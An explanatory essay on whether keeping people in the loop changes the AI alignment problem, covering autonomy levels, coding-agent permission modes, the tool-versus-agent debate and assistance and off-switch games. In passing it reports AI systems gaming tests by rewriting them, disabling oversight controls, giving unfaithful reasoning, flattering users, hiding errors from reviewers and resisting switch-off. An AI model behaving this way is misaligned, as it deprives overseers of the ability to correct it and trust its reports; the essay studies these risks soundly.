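# Augmented Intelligence and Autonomous AI: Does Keeping People in the Loop Change the Alignment Problem?

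## What augmented intelligence and autonomous AI mean

Augmented intelligence is AI built to improve a person's work or decisions while leaving the decisions to that person. Autonomous AI chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The difference is a matter of degree, and one product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Anyone who worries that an AI system might act on the wrong goals has a reason to prefer augmented intelligence, because if a person makes every decision, a system with bad goals can only make bad suggestions. How far that reasoning holds depends on what the person actually does.

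### One code change, three ways

A programmer might fix a bug with the help of a coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files and run commands on her computer. The agent can suggest a change and let her decide whether to make the edit herself. It can prepare the change and wait for her approval before editing any files. Or it can make the change without asking for approval, run the program to check whether the bug is gone, and move on to the next file.

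Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for all of these. In planning mode, according to Anthropic, it analyses the code and plans without editing source files. By default, it originally asked before every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which the system makes permission decisions itself while separate safeguards monitor actions before they run. Anthropic has since made that setting the default on several subscription plans. Another setting removes permission prompts altogether.

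The common names for these arrangements took shape in the debate over military robots. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a human takes part. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. The terms also apply to other work. A human is in the loop when an action does not happen until a person approves or performs it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

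The programmer is in the loop for both the suggested edit and the approved edit. With the unasked edit, she is on the loop if she is watching the screen and out of it if she is away. This is a weakness of the vocabulary, because the software is the same in both cases. People debating autonomous weapons met this problem early. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if human supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive went further, using "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Under either definition, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a supervisor has the formal power to intervene.

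"Human in the loop" has a second meaning in machine learning, where it refers to people whose feedback corrects a model as it learns. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, uses the term this way. This meaning does not specify who approves the model's actions once it is in use.

### A colleague or a tool

The idea that computers should work with people, and not just for them or in place of them, is older than most of the technology it needs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) complained that the computers of the time could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated in full. He had also recorded his own working hours in 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then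 needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but he based his division of labour on it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program had foreseen. The machine would calculate, simulate, plot and retrieve, fast enough that a person could think with it as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

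Two parts of Licklider's paper get less attention than its idea of the computer as a colleague. First, he distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully but couldn't. People stayed in those systems to do the jobs that couldn't feasibly be automated, "more to help than to be helped". That description fits some present-day human approvers uncomfortably well. Second, he expected the partnership to end. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. From this, he allowed about 15 years for using the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500. He presented collaboration as a long and productive interim, not as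 a permanent alternative to autonomous machines.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a more practical programme to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect lays out a building on a hillside and enters the floor and walls, and the clerk redraws the scene from any angle he chooses. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

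Engelbart treated the computer as one part of a larger system made up of a person and the language, artifacts and methods that person is trained to use. He borrowed the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim, but held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. So a better machine may achieve little if the person's methods and training don't change. He proposed computer programming as the first task to augment.

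Tong reads the two papers as the origin of a lasting split between AI as teammate and AI as tool. The contrast is useful, but Tong overdraws it. Licklider's partnership was hardly "co-equal", since people set its goals and the machine had "a clearly secondary status" even in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart also did not work "independently" of Licklider, whom he credited with the clearest general case for using modern computers in this way. The papers do differ in how much initiative they give the computer. Licklider was happy for it to suggest a course of action, and noted that SAGE, an American air-defence system, already did so. Engelbart's clerk mostly computes and displays what the architect asks for.

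Both ideas have modern versions. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) states that the company designs all its AI systems to augment people rather than replace them, and to act as support functions rather than separate autonomous entities. Most of the industry's recent attention has gone to "agents". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of the word. It quotes OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, and Anthropic's, which stresses that language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Under both definitions, the machine has considerable control over how the work gets done, and neither label specifies what is left for the user.

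### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. To make the levels comparable, the paper follows one request through all five, with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The example systems come from the paper and reflect the products of June 2025.

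| User's role | What happens to the request | What the user controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code | Everything; the agent acts only on request or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | Both edit a plan and divide the work; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
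| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The user can request changes but may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | The user says yes or no, and can list in advance which actions need approval | Devin, a coding agent |
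| Observer | The agent produces the full report by itself | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a system for automated research |

The user's change in role from consultant to approver is easy to miss but important. An agent that consults its user asks what the report should contain and look like. An agent that seeks approval has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm it. Confirming the agent's choice gives it much less information than answering an open question.

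The paper's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Claude Code is a decent illustration. Anthropic explains that the programmer can press Shift+Tab during a session to cycle through permission modes. This changes how much the agent may do without asking, but not how skilled it is.

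This seems right as a statement about what developers can choose, but it is shakier when it comes to measurement. Feng and colleagues propose a test that runs an agent on a set of tasks with no user, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent passes some threshold of success. The agent's autonomy level is the one at which it passes. But the result depends on capability, which the measure was supposed to exclude. A weak agent that never asks for anything would fail the early rounds and get a low autonomy level, even though its developers built it to run alone.

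An agent's autonomy level is an unreliable guide to its safety for two further reasons. First, the "user" in this framework is whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent, so a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Second, neighbouring levels can carry nearly the same risk. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only one click of approval before it can earn money on its own is about as risky as one that needs no click.

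The loop terms also do not map neatly onto these roles. An operator is always in the loop, and an observer is at best on the loop. An approver is in the loop only for the actions the agent brings to her, and she may not see the others. Unless she has listed the consequential actions beforehand, the agent has to identify them, and Feng and colleagues consider doing this reliably an open problem.

### The alignment problem, and advising against acting

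The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people want or value. It arises because nobody can write down everything they want, so developers give the system something easier to state or measure, such as a score, a set of examples or people's ratings of its answers. The system can then do well on that measure without doing what people want. Suppose the programmer wants a working program and asks for one that passes its tests. An agent could satisfy the request by rewriting the tests and leaving the program broken.

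Misalignment can also arise when training leaves a system with a goal that matches the intended one in every case the developers checked but differs in some other case. Or the system may have all the right goals but weigh them wrongly, for example by giving speed more weight relative to safety than its user would, which is called value misalignment. Misalignment is different from incompetence, where the system has the right goals but can't fix the program. A person looking at the broken program may struggle to tell whether the system was misaligned or incompetent.

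It also matters whose values count. IBM gives the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to flag risky borrowers. Wrongly flagging a sound applicant does little harm to the bank and a lot to the applicant, yet the bank generally sets the threshold. A loan officer who approves each decision is a human in the loop, but she works for the bank, so her presence does not by itself bring the applicant's interests into the decision.

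How much a person protects against a machine's errors depends heavily on whether it advises her or acts under her supervision. If she does nothing, bad advice has no effect, because somebody has to act on it. But a supervised system's bad action goes through unless she notices it, understands it and stops it in time. A lapse of attention is therefore far more dangerous when a person is "on the loop", supervising the system, than when she is "in the loop", deciding whether to act on its advice.

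Advice can still do harm, though, because an adviser influences what the person knows when she decides. If Engelbart's clerk had left the glare out of its calculations, the architect would have kept the window and regarded it as his own decision. Approval can also weaken over time until it is close to passive supervision, because approving a request without checking it is not much different from failing to stop an action. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", and of misaligned agents that gradually persuade disengaged users to approve risky actions.

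### Three questions about the person in the loop

The question of whether keeping people in the loop changes the alignment problem is too broad for evidence to settle, because a person can help in one respect and be useless or harmful in another. It helps to split the question into narrower ones.

How much a person can limit the harm from a misaligned system depends on whether she sees a bad action in time, recognises it as bad and has the power to refuse it. Records of approvals and reports of accidents provide direct evidence about this. But even if she blocks every bad action, the system's goals stay the same, so it remains misaligned and she will have to keep blocking it.

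A person in the loop may help the system learn what people want. Each correction, refusal or edit is evidence about her values, and a system that learned from it could become less misaligned, which would reduce the alignment problem itself. This works only if her responses reflect what she wants. If she approves things without reading them, the system gets evidence that she values whatever it happened to propose. Mathematical models can show when such learning is possible in principle, and experiments can test whether people and machines manage it.

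Keeping a person in the loop may add new ways to go wrong. IBM describes two tendencies that arise only when a person is involved. One is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's recommendation over their own reasoning, and the other is resistance, in which they override or refuse help they should have taken. A person and a machine might also do worse together than one of them would alone, or the person might slowly lose the skill that made them worth consulting. Testing for these problems requires controlled comparisons of people, machines and the two combined. Detecting the loss of skill requires studies that follow the same people for long enough to see it.

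## Arguments for keeping AI as an assistant, and the replies

Supporters of keeping AI as an assistant mostly argue that the design makes certain safeguards possible. A narrow task limits the damage the system can do, a person who makes the final decision can reject its advice, and someone remains accountable for the result. Critics mostly accept that these safeguards are possible, but doubt that they work in practice or that anyone will keep paying for them.

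### A narrow task limits the damage

A system can do harm only through the actions available to it, and developers who build it for a defined task choose those actions in advance. This limits the damage that even a system with bad goals can do, and the developers can estimate that limit before they release the system.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in the most detail. The paper, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sorts systems into five levels by what the model controls. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that the developers wrote; at the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs; at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. Up to the fourth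 level, developers control which code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. At the fifth, the system can create security breaches they didn't foresee.

To compare levels of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news and research, and asked how autonomy affects fourteen values. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy all grow as users give up control. Efficiency and helpfulness can grow too, which is in tension with their finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy. The classification is careful, but it doesn't measure how much harm systems at each level have done. It is plausible that risk rises as users give up control, but here that conclusion follows largely from how they define the levels.

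The best reply is that a system's access, not its task description, limits the damage it can do. A coding agent told to fix one bug may have a command line, which it can use to delete files or send data elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues themselves note that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could drain the account.

Coding agents also make it hard to say where full autonomy begins. They routinely write and run new code, so the top level already describes a common product. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent working in a sealed test environment. That definition seems better, but under it the constraints provide the protection, and the agent could work all night with nobody watching. The argument therefore supports restricting access, and gives no particular reason to keep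 a person in the loop.

### A person can refuse

If an AI system can't act without a person's approval, and people recognise at least some harmful proposals, their refusals will prevent some harm, whatever goals the system has. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it doesn't require solving the alignment problem first.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against each other. Human judgement worked here, but it relied on a second source of information. A reviewer who sees only the system's own account of its proposal is in a worse position.

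Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also rely on people's power to intervene, which they call responsible human oversight. On their three-level scale, a system at the first level pursues objectives it has been given, at the second adapts to changes around it, and at the third develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs code all night towards its user's goal could be fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues, but not for Adewumi and colleagues, because its user set the goal. The two papers would therefore prohibit different systems, despite having nearly the same title. Adewumi and colleagues' definition also makes their thesis partly circular, because "AI must not be fully autonomous" then means that AI which sets its own objectives needs responsible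 oversight. The paper leaves developers to decide what that oversight involves.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. They cite tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal, and findings that a model's written reasoning can leave out parts of how it reached its answer. These are good reasons to want a check on AI systems. A weaker argument relies on the OECD's count of AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had launched a few months earlier, and many more people were using AI and many more journalists were covering it, so the count could have risen even if no system had become more autonomous.

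Adewumi and colleagues' rebuttals to six counterarguments are similarly uneven. Some people hope that developers can simply make AI friendly. Adewumi and colleagues reply that developers already try, and that training on human feedback has produced systems that flatter users or exploit flaws in the scoring. They answer the claim that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical by pointing to humans' record of unethical behavior, which is fair. But their reply to critics who call people a bottleneck is that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That may be true, but it doesn't show that people aren't a bottleneck.

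The strongest reply to the argument from refusal comes from Adewumi and colleagues' own list of twelve arguments, one of which is that people trust AI blindly and accept its decisions without evaluating them. If so, having those same people approve its actions will achieve little. Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system less the more they use and trust it.

People can also refuse good proposals. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made mistakes, including misclicks.

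A simple formula shows when approval is worth having. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's proposed changes are bad. A reviewer catches a fraction c of the bad ones and wrongly refuses a fraction r of the good ones. If each bad change costs B, each wrongly refused change costs G and each review costs k, then the average gain from reviewing a change is:

qcB − (1 − q)rG − k

Say that reviewing a change takes a programmer 3 minutes, repairing a bad one takes 1,000 minutes, and wrongly refusing a good one wastes 10. She catches half of the bad changes and refuses 2 per cent of the good ones. If 1 per cent of changes are bad, each review saves her about 1.8 minutes on average. If the agent improves until only 0.4 per cent are bad, each review loses her about 1.2 minutes, although she is checking just as well as before. Approval still makes sense for actions where a mistake would be very costly,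 such as deleting a customer database. (The formula leaves out what the system could learn from her refusals, which mathematical models of assistance take into account.)

### Someone remains responsible

When a decision harms somebody, someone should be able to explain it, pay compensation or face punishment. A person can do these things, but a machine cannot in any useful sense, so a person should make the decisions that could do serious harm.

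Adewumi and colleagues give this a philosophical basis, citing the view that an ethical agent needs free will and conscious experience, which AI lacks. The argument doesn't depend on that view, because even a conscious machine would have no money to compensate anyone.

The reply is that naming a responsible person achieves little if that person could not have prevented the harm. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and he saw signs that operational pressure was turning them into rubber stamps. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Blaming a pilot who approves strikes faster than he can assess them may even shield the people who designed the system and set his pace.

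Somebody can also be responsible without approving each action. A company can answer for machinery it runs unattended, and it could answer for an AI agent in the same way. The argument does establish that somebody identifiable, with enough power to change a system, should answer for what the system does.

Adewumi and colleagues also give a reason for oversight that is unrelated to safety, so better alignment would not weaken it. They think employers should keep people in oversight roles even where full automation would be possible and profitable, because doing so is humane and gives workers a chance to learn new skills.

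### Collaboration as a research programme

Keeping people involved might also produce better technology. Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, argue for this in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026). They don't oppose automation in general, but they claim that AI can develop in several directions, that too much research goes into replacing workers, and that some attempts to automate all human labour are unpromising on technical and economic grounds. They say a small but growing number of businesses have come to agree after disappointing attempts at automation.

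Unger and Narayanan propose research problems for people who want to build collaborative agents. One is to make "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. This is hard partly because most professions leave no record of how they get things done. Software is unusual in having huge public archives of code and its revisions. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents produce finished programs in machine-readable form and never show source code. They think such agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that produce readable code can amplify programmers' abilities. They think many other professions are now in the same position as programming in that imaginary world.

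They also want agents fast enough for conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you could at best delegate to him, not work with him. Waiting also breaks what psychologists call flow, a state of absorption that depends on immediate feedback. Unger and Narayanan say that many programmers report losing flow, and feeling overloaded or burnt out, since they moved from writing code to supervising agents. They hypothesize that better design could restore flow or even increase it.

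They are also concerned that people usually give an agent a task, walk away and check the result. A person can be "in the loop" in this arrangement while being involved only at the start and the end. They want people to be able to steer the agent continually as it works.

This programme addresses some of the objections to human approval, because reviewers have more evidence when they can see how a result was produced. But findings on written reasoning suggest that the steps an agent displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. The data needed for collaboration can also be used for automation, and Unger and Narayanan point out that companies are already collecting records of how people work in order to automate more jobs.

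Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research group FAIR, apply a similar idea to AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They favour "co-improvement", in which people and AI choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, over AI that improves itself without people. They argue that collaboration should be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI is not yet ready to do the research alone. They also expect it to be safer because people can steer at each step. They propose building benchmarks for how well AI collaborates on research, then training systems to do better on them.

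Their expectation that AI will surpass people in more and more respects weakens the claim about speed. Once AI does most of the research better than people, waiting for a person could slow the research down. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself, so their proposal, like Licklider's symbiosis, describes a period of collaboration on the way to more autonomous machines. They say that people should always remain a necessary part of decisions, but that is a hope for how society will arrange things, and the argument about complementary skills doesn't guarantee it.

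Narayanan also ended *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a major machine-learning conference, with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". He recommends learning skills that complement AI. But he acknowledges that his general picture of AI's effects might not hold after a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement.

### The dispute over tool AI

An older version of this debate began in 2012, when GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, responded to repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. The charity wanted to ensure that any future superintelligent AI had goals compatible with human wishes. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, objected that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called "tool" AI.

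Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool AI on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to use or ignore it. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these steps, he argued, they can leave out the instruction to act, and the resulting tool wouldn't want anything, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. Since nearly all software could run this way, he thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI.

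Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that both steps are harder than they look. Software cannot examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so the first step needs a powerful search, which may find plans nobody anticipated. The second step has to choose what to tell the user. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a program that picks a simpler explanation needs some standard for choosing it. Judging explanations by the eventual outcome may favor a false one that leads the user to a good result, while judging them by how accurate the user's beliefs end up may favor a true one that leads to disaster. So the designers of a tool would need many of the same skills as the designers of a safe agent.

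Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, because getting approval would usually take too much time or effort, or add too little benefit.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan should consider all the resources its user has, including the tool itself. The tool may be the most useful of these, so its best advice might be to let the tool act.

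Gwern's objection is mainly about competition. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. This is a form of Amdahl's law from computing. For example, if a human overseer takes up half of a trading program's decision time, improving the program can at most double its speed. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Competitors who remove the person gain an advantage, even if their machine is worse in some other way.

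He also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. He adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. This is true by definition, but it only compares the best possible members of each class, and developers have no guarantee of finding the best agent. "Best" also refers to performance, whereas Karnofsky had preferred tools for their safety.

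### What became of the predictions

The agents of 2025 and 2026 support some of Karnofsky's argument. Claude Code's planning mode is close to the change he described to an agent's second step. But he was wrong about the default, at least for coding agents, since Claude Code now acts without asking by default on several plans. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to outrace rival teams and gain power, which he called short-sighted greed, but ordinary convenience turned out to be reason enough to build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the push for agents to business sense and what users want.

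This also supports Yudkowsky's point about the burden of asking, and Gwern's expectation that agents would win customers. Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up less well. Language models first gained their broad abilities by learning to predict a fixed body of text, the passive kind of training he expected to lose out. He later remarked on how well GPT-3, a model trained this way, could imitate agents. That makes the line between tools and agents harder to draw, but it doesn't show that acting was necessary for intelligence. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from its score, has since become important too. Weston and Foerster count its use on problems with checkable answers among the field's notable advances. Commercial success can't settle whether acting is necessary for intelligence, because people might prefer an equally intelligent agent just for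 the effort it saved them.

The long-run prediction remains open. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee giving his own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does nearly everything better than its rivals' people do, even when those people use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. This reasoning is sound if the AI is that good, but the disappointed businesses that Unger and Narayanan mention suggest that many systems aren't yet.

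### Advice that everyone follows

Limiting AI to giving advice offers less protection if people nearly always follow that advice. Gwern uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against him. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but it changes traffic because countless drivers follow its directions. Gwern also mentions Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each choose their fastest route make everyone's journey slower.

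In a standard example of this, 4,000 drivers are travelling from one town to another. Each of two routes has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 65 minutes. Then a very short link opens between the midpoints of the two routes, so drivers can use both narrow roads. An app that picks each driver's fastest route will send everyone that way, and the journey now takes 80 minutes. Any driver who ignored the app and took a wide road would take 85 minutes.

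Every driver in this example can refuse the app's advice, but refusing only makes her own journey longer. The app hasn't misled anyone. The example is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal because he looked for the danger in AI deceiving people or carrying out actions itself, and the harm here requires neither. Advice and action still aren't equivalent, because a driver who sees a flooded road ahead can turn round, and a self-driving car might not.

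### A loyal assistant with a bad user

The argument from refusal assumes that the person refusing has better aims than the machine. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines what could happen if she doesn't, using hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system had the wrong goals, it might take power from humanity. If it reliably did what its users wanted, a malicious user could take power with its help. A badly misaligned system would be less useful to that user, because she couldn't rely on it to carry out her plans.

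They regard this as a trade-off that depends on circumstances, and think some alignment methods could in principle avoid it. But they argue that many current methods plausibly raise the risk of misuse. They recommend more robust systems, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance.

Their worst cases require a machine powerful enough to dominate humanity, so we can learn little from them about how much damage today's assistants could do. But even a much weaker assistant that helps a chemist or a programmer do more will also help one who wants to hurt people. If developers make it refuse harmful requests, they take part of the decision away from the user. Augmented intelligence leaves the decision with a person, and whether that is good depends on the person and on who else can stop her.

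### Work made to win approval

A reviewer's record can also be falsely reassuring if developers train the system on her approval. This training rewards the system both for avoiding errors and for making errors that she doesn't notice.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 contain a serious error. The reviewer catches 90 of these and lets 10 through. After training on her approvals, the agent makes only 50 serious errors in 1,000 pieces, but they are mostly of kinds she tends to miss. She now catches 10 and lets 40 through, four times as many as before. The agent seems to her to have improved enormously, because she rejects 10 pieces of work where she used to reject 90.

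These numbers are invented, and training could instead remove hidden errors along with the obvious ones. The outcome will depend on the task and on what else developers reward. A programmer can run the code, and tests the agent has never seen may expose errors she overlooked. Someone reviewing a research plan or a safety argument often has no such test. Weston and Foerster hope AI will help people find flaws in AI designs. It might, but a second system trained on the same people's approval could easily miss the same flaws.

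### How well people check, and at what cost

Most of these disputes depend on quantities that nobody can work out from first principles. We can show by argument that a reviewer might stop a harmful action, but we would have to measure how many she stops after her two-hundredth approval of the day, how many good actions she blocks, and how much she slows the work.

Researchers can measure all of these. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes concrete tests of how well people supervise AI, along with studies of when they hand over control and how easily they can take it back. Researchers could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many reviewers find, then compare the results with those of the agent working alone. The results will probably differ a good deal between tasks, because a crashed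 program is much easier to notice than an omission in a well-written report.

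## Mathematical models of an AI that helps a person

A person who approves an AI system's actions can block some of the bad ones, but this doesn't change the system's goals. Some researchers have therefore modelled a system whose only goal is to get a person what she wants. It starts out unsure what that is and treats her behaviour as evidence. Under some conditions, such a system achieves its goal better if it asks before acting and lets her switch it off. The models define those conditions exactly, which makes it easier to see how they could fail to hold.

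### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both have acted in state s.
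- Θ, the set of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀, the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The initial state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know P₀. On each turn, they see the current state, act, and observe each other's action. They share the goal of maximizing the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ). If the robot is a coding agent, θ might describe how much the programmer values readable code relative to fast code.

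The assistance game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person wants from what she does. The robot in this game tries to help the person achieve her goals instead of adopting them as its own. If it infers from her morning routine that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

This setup assumes that designers can build a machine whose real objective is the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because designers who could describe the right reward could program it in. But a system can also learn the wrong goal in training. Assistance games help little with this problem, because the machine they model lacks only information about what the person wants, while a system with the wrong goal could have that information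 and still pursue something else.

The game also has only one human. If she is the loan officer from IBM's example, θ describes what she wants, and the applicant's interests count only as far as she cares about them.

### Why it pays to watch, wait and teach

A small example from the same paper shows how the shared reward changes both players' behaviour. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

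If the robot had to act first, its best choice would be to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her whatever she prefers. Suppose she much prefers staples, with θ at 0.1. If the robot waits and sees her make two staples, it will make 90 staples, worth 81 to her. Waiting has value because what the robot sees can change what it does. Asking a question has value for the same reason, as long as the answer is worth more than the delay.

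The human also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose she slightly prefers staples, with θ at 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act this way would learn only that θ is below 0.5, so it would estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

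Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulations where a robot watched a demonstration to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. They drew 500 random sets of values and compared demonstrations that collected the most reward with demonstrations chosen to be informative. A demonstrator who only collects reward goes to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The informative demonstrations did better on all three measures. But an algorithm played the human, so we can't tell from this result whether people teach this well.

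A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can remain uncertain about a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses robots that assume the person acts as if she were alone. Suppose the robot thinks two goals are equally likely. Under her true goal one action is best, but under the other goal that action ties with a second one. When she takes the first action, the robot's confidence in her true goal rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, even if it is certain that she never makes mistakes, because somebody with the other goal would have done the same thing half the time. The paper calls this an inference ceiling and links it to robots that resist correction.

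Teaching works best when each side knows how the other will interpret its actions. The best pair of strategies in an assistance game assumes that the players can agree on them before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is infeasible, since nobody can program the human, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

### The off-switch game

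A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that is unsure of its goal would leave its off switch enabled.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

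Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If the human never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to defer, even though it thinks the action is probably good and nobody programmed it to respect the switch.

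Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

Deferring to the person is better than acting at once as long as the person's error rate, e, is below about 0.44. The robot should defer even to somebody who is wrong two times in five, because the possible harm is large and the robot has so little information.

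A confident robot has much less reason to defer. If it assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, acting is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so the limit on her error rate e falls to about 0.06. Even a perfect human would add only 0.6, and any loss from asking would reduce that gain.

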